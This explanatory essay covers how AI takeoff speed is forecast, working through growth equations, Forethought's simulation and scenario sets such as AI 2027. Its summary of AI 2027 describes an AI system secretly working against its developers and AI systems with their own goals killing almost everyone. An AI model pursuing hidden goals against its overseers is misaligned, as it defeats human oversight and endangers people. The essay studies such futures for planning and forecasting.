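# Scenario Analysis and Uncertainty Quantification in AI Takeoff Forecasts

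## What a takeoff forecast predicts, and what makes it uncertain

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating a large part of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. It matters because governments, companies and the public would have to carry out much of their response to very capable AI before or during the takeoff, and nobody knows whether that leaves them months or decades.

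In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now try to quantify Good's argument. They borrow growth models from economics, estimate the inputs from the record of AI research, and write scenarios that follow one possible course of events step by step. Both the inputs and the models are uncertain, so much of the work is estimating how wrong a forecast could be.

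*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. AI can improve AI software (the algorithms, data and training methods), design better chips and, with robots, build more chips. These loops run at very different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. Software research also happens entirely on computers, so AI companies can automate it first. Many takeoff models therefore start with the software loop alone and hold the amount of computing hardware, or compute, fixed.

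### Several meanings of "fast"

Forecasts of takeoff speed estimate the time between two AI milestones, and forecasters choose different milestones. AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes both scenarios and models, measures takeoff speed as the number of years from the automated coder (AC) to superintelligence (ASI). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the AC milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. ASI is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's model, "much better" means that the gap between the ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

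Another measure of takeoff speed is the number of years AI takes to go from doing 20% of all economic tasks to doing 100%. That time depends as much on factories, laws and customers as on algorithms.

Another measure, which needs no end point, is the number of years of AI progress, at the recent pace, that would fit into a single year once AI does all AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a probability of about 60% to more than three years and about 20% to more than ten. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software, has lately grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress means a factor of about 1,000. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, and its model assumes that only software improves, so three years of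 overall progress in one year would take six years' worth of software progress at the recent pace.

The same takeoff can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. Suppose that a company goes from AC to ASI in ten months. The economy might still need many years to get from 20% to 100% automation, because even superhuman systems would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Or suppose that software makes five years of progress in one year, then stalls short of ASI until new chips arrive. That takeoff is fast by Forethought's measure and slow by the AI Futures Project's.

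An advantage of the compression measure is that people can already estimate it, at least roughly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the internal research of the AI company Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central result that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on the company's own capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year now brings about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

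METR would accept any figure from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and it warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The 2026 figure of two is also not directly comparable with Forethought's three, because Forethought counts only from full automation and assumes constant compute, whereas people still direct the research at Anthropic and its compute is still growing.

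### The growth equation

Most models of the software loop share an equation that economists wrote for technology in general. Chan and colleagues use it in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. Below 1, it gives less than twice the progress, since researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how fast new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, E^λ / A^β. Better software lowers this rate by an amount that depends on β, and only more research effort can raise it.

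While humans do the research, E grows slowly. Now let AI do all of it. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to software quality: E = kA, where k is a constant. Put that into the equation and it becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β and c = k^λ.

The argument depends heavily on the step E = kA. This step holds almost by definition for gains in running efficiency, but for gains in ability it also requires assuming that a smarter system counts as proportionally more researchers, which Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable.

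The growth rate is now c · A^ε, so each doubling of A multiplies the rate by 2^ε, and the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long. Doublings therefore get shorter if ε is positive and longer if it is negative. If ε is zero, software grows exponentially at a steady rate.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. These give ε = 0.39, so each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace of software gains in training efficiency. The doublings run as follows.

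| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Software relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 times |
| All further doublings | shrinking towards 0 | 19.0 | no limit |

After nine doublings, progress runs more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to a finite time, 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. This total depends on how the 4.5 months are interpreted. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get 19.00 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but 16.65 if 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the growth rate at the starting instant, because the rate is already rising during the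 first doubling.

Nobody in this literature expects software to become infinitely good in month 19. Some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips can only run so fast, as Chan and colleagues note, so the equation must fail before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares this to how physicists treat an infinity in a model, as a sign that something outside the model must take over. The curve could still describe a large part of the growth quite well. Forethought's model accounts for the limit by lowering the returns to research a little with each doubling, until they reach zero at a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point.

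Most of the debate is about the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. Because ε = β(r − 1), each doubling takes less time than the last exactly when r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues describe r as the number of times that software doubles when research effort doubles once. If one doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of software, the improved software supplies more than enough extra AI labour for the next doubling, which comes sooner. In the worked example, r is 1.39.

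Papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, and they nearly coincide here because β is so close to 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, however, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

The value of λ in the example is also suspect. As λ is usually interpreted, it cannot exceed 1, because a second team working alongside the first should add no more than the first did. An estimate of 1.40 suggests that something besides research effort was driving the measured progress. The obvious candidate is compute, which grew quickly over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that this growth could bias r upwards.

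The threshold at r = 1 determines whether progress accelerates after full automation, not how large a jump it makes at the moment of automation. A takeoff can therefore be fast even if progress slows down from the first day. Forethought's range for the initial jump is a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. An eightfold jump would shorten its assumed software doubling time from 3 months to about 11 days. If the feedback loop were weak, so that each doubling took 20% longer than the last, software would still double about 11 times in the first year, compared with 4 times at the old pace.

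### Parameters, structure and chance

Even if the equation is right, the outcome depends on λ, β and the first doubling time, and nobody knows these well. This is parameter uncertainty. For one of the three research fields behind the worked example, the 90% credible interval for r runs from 0.38 to 2.71. If β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the top of the interval gives infinitely many doublings within about six and a half months. At the bottom, each doubling takes about one and a half times as long as the last, and the loop fades. The total time is proportional to the first doubling time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for the efficiency of language models, which would stretch the 19 months to 25. Forecasters usually handle this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo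 simulation, which runs the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from the stated ranges.

Forecasts also face structural uncertainty, because better estimates of r would not help if software follows a different equation. Modellers raise A to a power because it is convenient, and Ord shows how much the results depend on that choice. In his alternative, A grows in proportion to A · log A, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Early on, the two laws are hard to tell apart. If both start at the same pace and speed up by 31% over the first doubling, as in the worked example, then after three doublings the power law runs at 2.25 times its starting pace and the logarithmic one at 1.93 times. After nine doublings, the figures are 11.4 and 3.8. Someone who fitted the power law to the first three doublings could be quite confident about its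 parameters and still have the wrong curve.

A missed forecast does not show whether the parameters or the model were wrong. In August 2026, the most aggressive of AI Futures Project's model-based distributions gave a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the factor was about 1.7. They considered changes to both the parameters and the model as explanations but reached no firm answer. The miss may also be smaller than it looks, because METR would not rule out a total speed-up of only 1.3.

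Chance would make the forecast uncertain even if the equation and all its parameters were known. Li and colleagues keep the exponents of the worked example but let improvements arrive at random times, which replaces the single date of the infinity with a distribution of dates. For example, a company can have bad luck with its experiments for half a year even if everyone estimated λ correctly.

### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

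Claims about takeoff differ in what they commit their authors to. A scenario describes a path that the future could take, with or without a probability attached. *AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows an intelligence explosion through 2027, and many readers took the date for a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The median is later than the most likely year when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Other members had later medians, so the post suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

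A scenario can also omit any claim about likelihood. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation and says only that it is plausible enough to aim for.

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. Chan and colleagues project a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half, on the conditions that r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears. If a compute shortage stopped the loop in month eight, the second condition would have failed, but the calculation would still be correct. Critics of a projection therefore have to challenge its assumptions or show that its authors treat them as likely without saying so.

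A probabilistic forecast gives a probability or a distribution for a defined outcome, and others can score it once the outcome is known. Eli Lifland and colleagues published such distributions in August 2026 for the arrival of AC. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. These forecasts date the start of a takeoff but don't predict how long it will last. In November the group judged it likely that a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher that makes a company's human researchers redundant, would arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put that at under 50% and complained that people who compare "timelines" are often dating different events.

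Forethought's 60% probability of three years of progress in one year looks like a forecast, but it comes from running one set of equations over ranges of parameters, so it covers parameter uncertainty and very little structural uncertainty. Forethought says that nobody should trust the exact numbers. AI Futures Project addresses the same problem by publishing its authors' overall judgements alongside the model's output, which lets them adjust for what the model gets wrong.

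The group's August dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows it down substantially. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such a slowdown in September, and several rival companies backed him. If they follow through, the condition fails, and a late arrival of AC would not count against anyone's median.

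## How takeoff scenarios are built

Takeoff scenarios take two main forms. Some writers describe a single course of events in as much detail as they can defend, which lets readers check whether each step follows from the last. Others write a set of shorter scenarios that differ in a few chosen assumptions, to show how changing an assumption affects the outcome.

### One storyline: AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a takeoff. In early 2026 its AI systems make algorithmic research 50% faster, and by January 2027 they triple its pace. China steals one of the models, AI takes over coding, and superintelligence follows within about a year. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system is working against them. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October 2027, and a committee of company and government officials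 has to decide whether to carry on.

AI 2027 was written in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until it reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. Working in order makes it harder to bend events towards a chosen ending, because each period has to start with the chips, models and rivalries in place at the end of the previous one. The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

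AI 2027 mostly extrapolates trends in compute, algorithms and test scores through the end of 2026. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so the forecast relies on guesses about how much those trends accelerate. AI 2027 gives a plausible range for the pace of the progress it describes for 2027, from up to about five times faster to five times slower, or from ten weeks to five years.

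*AI 2027* has two endings. The team first wrote the one they found most plausible, in which the committee votes to continue and AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030. They then went back to the vote and wrote a slowdown ending in which humans stay in control. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that the team wanted to show what success might look like and feared that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

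For the hopeful ending, the team also spent a while trying to describe a good outcome that didn't depend on solving alignment (making an AI system's goals match its developers' intentions) within a slowdown of two or three months. They could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that they believed. This difficulty is evidence about how the team sees world politics more than about world politics itself, but a probability of success alone would not have revealed it. They kept the short slowdown, in which humanity gets rather lucky, but do not recommend it as a plan.

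AI 2027 kept its dates after Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028, partly because of how it was built. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the compute figures in a finished draft fairly easily, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as slow, would have taken a lot of rewriting. The group's timelines and takeoff models came late and mostly explained the authors' reasoning, although the takeoff model influenced the spacing of the milestones. The more a scenario's events depend on one another, the more rewriting each change of mind requires, so the story falls behind its authors' beliefs.

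Detail also makes a story less likely to come true. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems have in *AI 2027*. Picking the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this. In his example, some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few drastic events, though each extra one would have given critics another event to criticize as far-fetched.

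### Sets of scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) contains five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings. In Plateau, for example, AI companies run short of good training data, and in 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors leave and people slowly learn to use the AI they have. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

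In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They quantify these futures by extrapolating the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. In the stalled future, the time horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In the slowing future, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the accelerating future, each is 10% faster. This acceleration is milder than in the worked example of the growth equation, where each doubling took 24% less time than the last, although that example measured doublings of software quality.

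| Work | Paths | Period | What separates the paths | Who advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | One storyline, two endings | 2025 to 2030 | The vote on slowing down | More than 100 people, about 25 tabletop exercises |
| Centre for Future Generations | Five scenarios, ten endings | 2025 to between 2029 and 2032 | Fast or gradual progress; one dominant developer or several | 20 experts from outside industry |
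| Hobbs and colleagues | Four scenarios, eight variants | To 2030 | Rate of progress; variants change the mix of abilities | Nine interviewed experts, then an OECD expert group |

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of scenarios meant as a shared baseline for planning across departments. The office worked on it with the AI Security Institute and experts from government, academia and industry.

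These projects are less independent than they look. The Centre for Future Generations consulted experts including Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson of Forethought, and Hobbs and Docherty, who later wrote the OECD paper. All of these works treat AI-automated research as the main route to a fast takeoff, partly because a small group of people read each other's drafts.

### From a question to a set

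A set of scenarios starts with a question, because the question determines which differences between scenarios matter. The Centre for Future Generations, which has published its method in unusual detail, asked what policymakers should prepare for and listed 25 drivers that could change a major decision about AI. A driver is worth varying across scenarios if it is both uncertain and consequential. Varying a driver that has little effect produces near-duplicates, and a driver whose outcome is almost certain should be the same in every scenario.

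The team also wanted drivers that were as causally independent as possible, so it cut the list to nine by removing causes that work mainly through other drivers, such as a global recession, and consequences of other drivers, such as job losses. It dropped a sudden takeoff, defined as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, because its main effect seemed to be raising the risk of misalignment. Only one of the nine drivers still concerns takeoff speed, and it is a yes-or-no question about whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold. That may be enough for scenarios about policy in general, but a study of how long a takeoff lasts would need to cut the list differently.

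The next step is to combine the values of the drivers. The usual method takes two extreme values for each of two drivers, which gives four scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI scenarios, shows how quickly the number of combinations grows. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the EU could enforce competition law against AI developers, had 486 possible combinations, and Kilian and colleagues, with 14 drivers, had 15,116,544.

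Hua and Belfield examined each driver separately, but this hides how the drivers interact. For example, human-level AI in twenty years may seem safer than in five when timing is considered alone, but the earlier date might be better if alignment turns out to be easy. Kilian and colleagues instead asked experts about each driver and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers, so their scenarios can be no better than the experts' forecasts.

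Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations looked for pairs and triplets of values that do not belong together and discarded every combination that contained one. One of its four rules excludes an escalating arms race between America and China without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. The four rules leave 210 combinations. The team then used its judgement to reduce these to about ten, grouping similar futures and asking which ones were essential.

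The rules also contain assumptions that are easy to miss. One excludes futures without an international agreement in which some developer leads its competitors by at least a year while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but a Chinese company with a one-year lead would satisfy both, so the rule excludes that possibility too. Another rule removes futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers.

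The team then wrote the surviving paths year by year. Scenarios with the same early history share the same opening text until an event separates them. Reviewers changed some of the plots. The Arms Race scenario originally led to open conflict, but the team added a second ending after experts argued that a long, tense standoff was just as relevant. The team chose the numbers to fit the plots. For example, training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The figures therefore cannot serve as evidence that the plots are realistic.

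Finally, scenario builders name signs that would show which path is under way. It helps to define these signs precisely. For automated research, the Centre for Future Generations set a threshold of a threefold speed-up, which METR's central estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, does not reach. A sign must also differ between the paths it is meant to distinguish. Diplomacy and Arms Race have the same initial growth in compute and the same progress in automating research up to 2027, so until then observers would have to watch the governments to tell the two paths apart.

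### Four takeoffs from two drivers

The method is easier to judge on a small case. Take two drivers from the growth equation: whether the returns to research, r, are above or below 1, and whether compute keeps growing or stalls when AI takes over the research. More chips can run more AI researchers, so research effort is now proportional to software quality times compute. The proportional growth rate of software becomes

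c · A^(λ−β) · C^λ

where C is compute relative to its starting level. Let λ be 0.7 throughout, and let β be 0.5 or 1, so that r is 1.4 or 0.7. Software starts at a pace of one doubling every three months, and compute either doubles every year or stays fixed.

| r | Compute | Software doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Growing | 9.0 | No finite answer | Equation reaches infinity after 15.5 months |
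| 1.4 | Stalled | 5.8 | No finite answer | Equation reaches infinity after 21.6 months |
| 0.7 | Growing | 3.5 | 2.9 | Settles towards 2.3 a year |
| 0.7 | Stalled | 2.9 | 1.8 | Keeps slowing |

With high returns and growing compute, software becomes about 500 times better in a year, and the takeoff ends only when it reaches a limit that the equation leaves out. If compute stalls, the same thing happens about six months later. Chip export controls or an electricity shortage would delay the acceleration in this scenario but not prevent it.

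Compute matters far more when returns (r) are low. While compute grows, software growth settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute, or 2.3 doublings a year in this scenario. Progress ends up slower than at the start, even though AI does all the research. If compute also stalls, the feedback loop fades, and software doubles only 1.3 times in the third year.

The four paths are coherent and clearly different, and a policymaker could learn something from them. But dividing the grid into halves obscures how similar or different some cases are. If compute stalls, software doubles 3.8 times in the first year with r at 0.95 and 4.2 times with r at 1.05. These nearly identical cases fall in opposite halves of the grid, while r = 1.05 falls in the same half as r = 1.4.

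The timing of a stall matters as much as whether one happens. If r is 1.4 and compute grows for a year before stalling, the equation reaches infinity only about a week later than with no stall. The drivers can also affect each other, since a visible acceleration might attract money for more chips or lead governments to restrict them.

Returns can also change during the takeoff. Suppose that compute is fixed and r is 1.4 for the first year, then drops to 0.7 because the easier ideas have run out. Software doubles 5.8 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 2.4 times in the third. This scenario matches the runaway case for the first year, but it fits in neither half of the grid.

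The table's largest omission is the jump in speed at full automation. Forethought's median estimate is an eightfold jump, but the table assumes none. If an eightfold jump is added to the weakest of the four cases, with r at 0.7 and compute stalled, software doubles 9.8 times in the first year, more than in the strongest case without a jump. For anyone preparing for the first year of a takeoff, it would be better to make the size of the jump one of the axes.

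### What a set can claim

A finished set of scenarios gives some evidence that each one is coherent, because somebody has tried to write it out year by year and experts have looked for contradictions. But checking drivers in pairs and triplets won't catch a conflict that appears only when four of them combine.

A four-cell grid covers every combination of its two drivers, since r is either above 1 or it isn't, but it doesn't account for drivers that its builders left out. Hobbs and colleagues write that their scenarios are not a "collectively exhaustive" summary, and they give an example of an omitted path, in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slowing and continued progress, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. A set of four or ten scenarios cannot show how much of that range it represents,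 and neither the OECD paper nor the Centre for Future Generations assigns probabilities to its scenarios.

Scenario builders generally say they aim to help people plan rather than to predict what will happen. The Centre for Future Generations wants policymakers to test their plans against different futures and find which plans hold up. An earlier British report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, likewise describes scenarios as a tool for finding a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions. *AI 2027*, by contrast, states that its goal is predictive accuracy.

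Scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses in a plan. If a plan depends on chip controls to stop a takeoff, a scenario with high returns to research and stalled compute is enough to show how the plan could fail, however unlikely that scenario may be. Scenarios are less useful as reassurance, because a plan that survives every scenario in a set may still fail in a future that the builders discarded or never thought of.

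Convergence Analysis argues for using scenarios as a complement to forecasting. It accepts that most strategies will work in some futures and fail in others, so planners have to decide which futures are more likely. In its view, scenarios can help planners find the questions worth forecasting, but they don't replace the forecasts.

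## Carrying parameter uncertainty through a growth model

A grid of scenarios gives each driver only two values, whereas a Monte Carlo simulation draws each input from a probability distribution over a range of values.

The modeller gives every uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value for each input at random, runs the growth model with those values, and records the outcome, such as the number of months to a milestone. It repeats this thousands of times with fresh draws. The modeller then sorts the outcomes. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone within ten months, ten months is the 10th percentile, and the run in the middle of the list gives the median.

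Extra draws reduce only sampling error. With 10,000 draws, a probability near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. If the range for r is wrong, a million draws will shrink the standard error further but won't correct the estimate.

### A model in four lines

Forethought's model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, is small enough to run by hand. It begins when an AI company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds compute fixed from then on. The simulation samples four inputs.

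| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, f | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research at the start, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of AI labour doubles overnight. At p = 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress 23% faster. p equals the λ of the growth equation multiplied by the share of research input that comes from labour rather than from computing power for experiments, so r is p/β in this model.

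Here p − β takes the place of ε in the growth equation, so each doubling of software multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−p). Since β = p/r, this factor can also be written as 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The whole simulation repeats four lines, one pass for each doubling of software:

```
software      = 2 × software
time          = time + doubling_time
doubling_time = doubling_time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))
r             = r − r0/N
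```

The first doubling time is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace, three months, divided by f. In the last line, r0 is the starting value of r and N is the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling. The subtraction brings r to zero at the ceiling, but progress begins to slow much sooner, once r drops below 1. A run that starts at r = 1.2 reaches r = 1 after a sixth of the N doublings, and a run that starts at r = 2 reaches it after half of them.

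The shape of a distribution can matter as much as its end points. Forethought draws the ceiling uniformly and the other three inputs log-uniformly. A log-uniform draw gives equal ratios equal probability, so f is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. For r, a log-uniform draw from 0.4 to 3.6 is above 1 in 58% of runs, which is the basis for Forethought's statement that progress will probably accelerate (about 60%). A uniform draw between the same limits would be above 1 in 81% of runs.

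### From doublings to years of progress

The simulation counts software doublings, while the published results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace. At one doubling every three months, software doubles four times a year. Software supplied only half of overall progress, so a year of overall progress counts as eight doublings. Three years of overall progress within one year therefore means 24 doublings in that year, and ten years of progress means 80.

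The ceiling needs converting too. The paper turns years into doublings at a rate of four a year, and these are easy to misread as doublings of software. If they were, N would lie between 24 and 64, no run could produce more than eight years of progress, and the published probability of ten years would have to be zero.

But the four doublings are of effective compute. Forethought assumes that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of software, because it lets a company train a more capable model as well as a cheaper one. Four doublings of effective compute therefore equal eight of software, and N lies between 48 and 128. That fits the published results, and the calculations below use it. A small mismatch remains, because four doublings are a factor of 16, while Forethought elsewhere equates a year of progress with a factor of ten.

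### Two draws by hand

Suppose the computer draws a slow case with f = 4, r = 0.7 and a ceiling 8 years away (N = 64), and later a fast case with f = 16, r = 2 and a ceiling 14 years away (N = 112). In both cases, p is 0.3. Neither draw is extreme, since about a quarter of draws have an f of 4 or less and about a quarter have 16 or more. Similarly, roughly a quarter have an r of 0.7 or less and roughly a quarter have 2 or more.

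In the slow case, the first doubling takes 3/4 of a month, or 22.8 days. The exponent in the third line is 0.3 × (1/0.7 − 1) = 0.129, and 2^0.129 is 1.093, so the second doubling takes 25.0 days. Then r falls by 0.7/64, to 0.689, and the loop repeats. In the fast case, the first doubling takes 5.7 days, the exponent is −0.15, and the second doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the first.

| Doubling | Slow case: r | Slow case: days | Fast case: r | Fast case: days |
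|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 22.8 | 2.000 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.689 | 25.0 | 1.982 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 27.4 | 1.964 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 30.3 | 1.946 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 33.6 | 1.929 | 3.8 |

The first five doublings take 139 days in the slow case and 23 days in the fast case. By the end of the first year, the slow case reaches just under ten doublings, or 1.2 years of progress. The fast case passes three years of progress after about eight weeks and ten years after about ten weeks, and it ends the year at roughly 98 doublings, or 12 years of progress.

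In the fast case, software doubles about every four hours when progress is quickest, halfway to the ceiling. That seems hard to achieve when training a new leading model takes months. Forethought tried a variant of its growth model that accounts for retraining. In the variant, training time must halve each time the pace of progress doubles, and shortening it uses up one doubling of software. At the start of the fast case, the pace then doubles after every 7.7 doublings of software instead of every 6.7. The shortest doubling time rises only to about five hours. The variant still assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs for as long as the software keeps improving.

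Setting all four inputs to their medians gives a much less extreme run. The doubling time starts at 11.4 days, falls to 8.6 days after 15 doublings, and then lengthens as r drops below 1. The model produces about 35 doublings in the first year, equivalent to 4.4 years of progress.

### What the simulation gives

Forethought's full set of draws produced these probabilities:

| Years of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
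|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

The left-hand column rounds to Forethought's headline figures of 60% and 20%. The right-hand column is more surprising, because 72% of the runs that fit three years of progress into one year complete that progress within four months.

Comparing the simulation with steady progress shows the effect of the feedback loop. If software kept doubling at its initial pace, three years of progress in one year would require f to be at least 6, which happens in 60% of draws. The simulation gives 57%, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out, and the headline probability depends mostly on the size of the initial jump. Three years of progress in four months would require an f of at least 18 at a steady pace, which happens in 21% of draws, compared with 41% in the simulation. Ten years in four months would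 require an f of 60, far outside the range, yet 12% of runs progress that fast. Someone who accepts the initial jump but rejects the feedback loop could agree with almost all of the first column but would have to reject most of the second.

The retraining variant changes each of the four probabilities by at most about two percentage points. Two runs of the basic model in the same paper differ by one point, so some of that change may be noise. In another variant, the speed-up builds gradually over the five years before full automation instead of arriving all at once, and Forethought reports that its broad conclusion still holds. Forethought also roughly calculates that the basic model gives about a 20% chance of a software explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, which is ten years of progress in 13 months.

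When the paper came out, one reader objected that the model was far more elaborate than the evidence behind it, and asked why a better learning algorithm than the brain's should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that the model was only four lines long and that the simulation, unlike an informal guess, showed what his estimates implied and let others enter their own. He agreed it was fair to say that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the range he had used, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes, as described in the discussion of Forethought's paper.

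Davidson's defence is sound for the middle of the distribution. With the other inputs at their medians, doubling the distance to the ceiling from 11 to 22 years raises the first year's progress from 4.4 years to only about 5.9. But the critic's objection matters for the tail, because no draw of the ceiling exceeds 16 years, so no run can produce more progress than that. Forethought's conclusion that progress won't become 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift therefore restates an assumption, and the simulation adds no evidence for it.

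### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's larger 2023 model, the Full Takeoff Model, covers the whole economy and lets compute grow. It defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could perform all of them. The definition depends on what AI could do, whether or not companies use it.

The model simulates the economy in time steps. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three production functions turn capital, labour and effective compute into goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their outputs determine how much capital and compute are available in the next step, and how efficient its chips and algorithms are. The largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. When AI can do more tasks, all three outputs increase, including the research that makes the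 next training run bigger.

Two inputs are especially important. One is the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, with a median estimate of about 10^36 arithmetic operations using 2022 algorithms. The other is how much less computation is needed to train AI that can do the first 20% of those tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times less. The takeoff is short if that gap is small or if AI is already improving fast when it can do 20% of the tasks.

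The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and ran 10,000 draws, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. It also ran a version with a more aggressive distribution for the training requirement. The main version gave these results:

| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of economic tasks | Years from 20% to 100% of research tasks | AI able to do all cognitive tasks |
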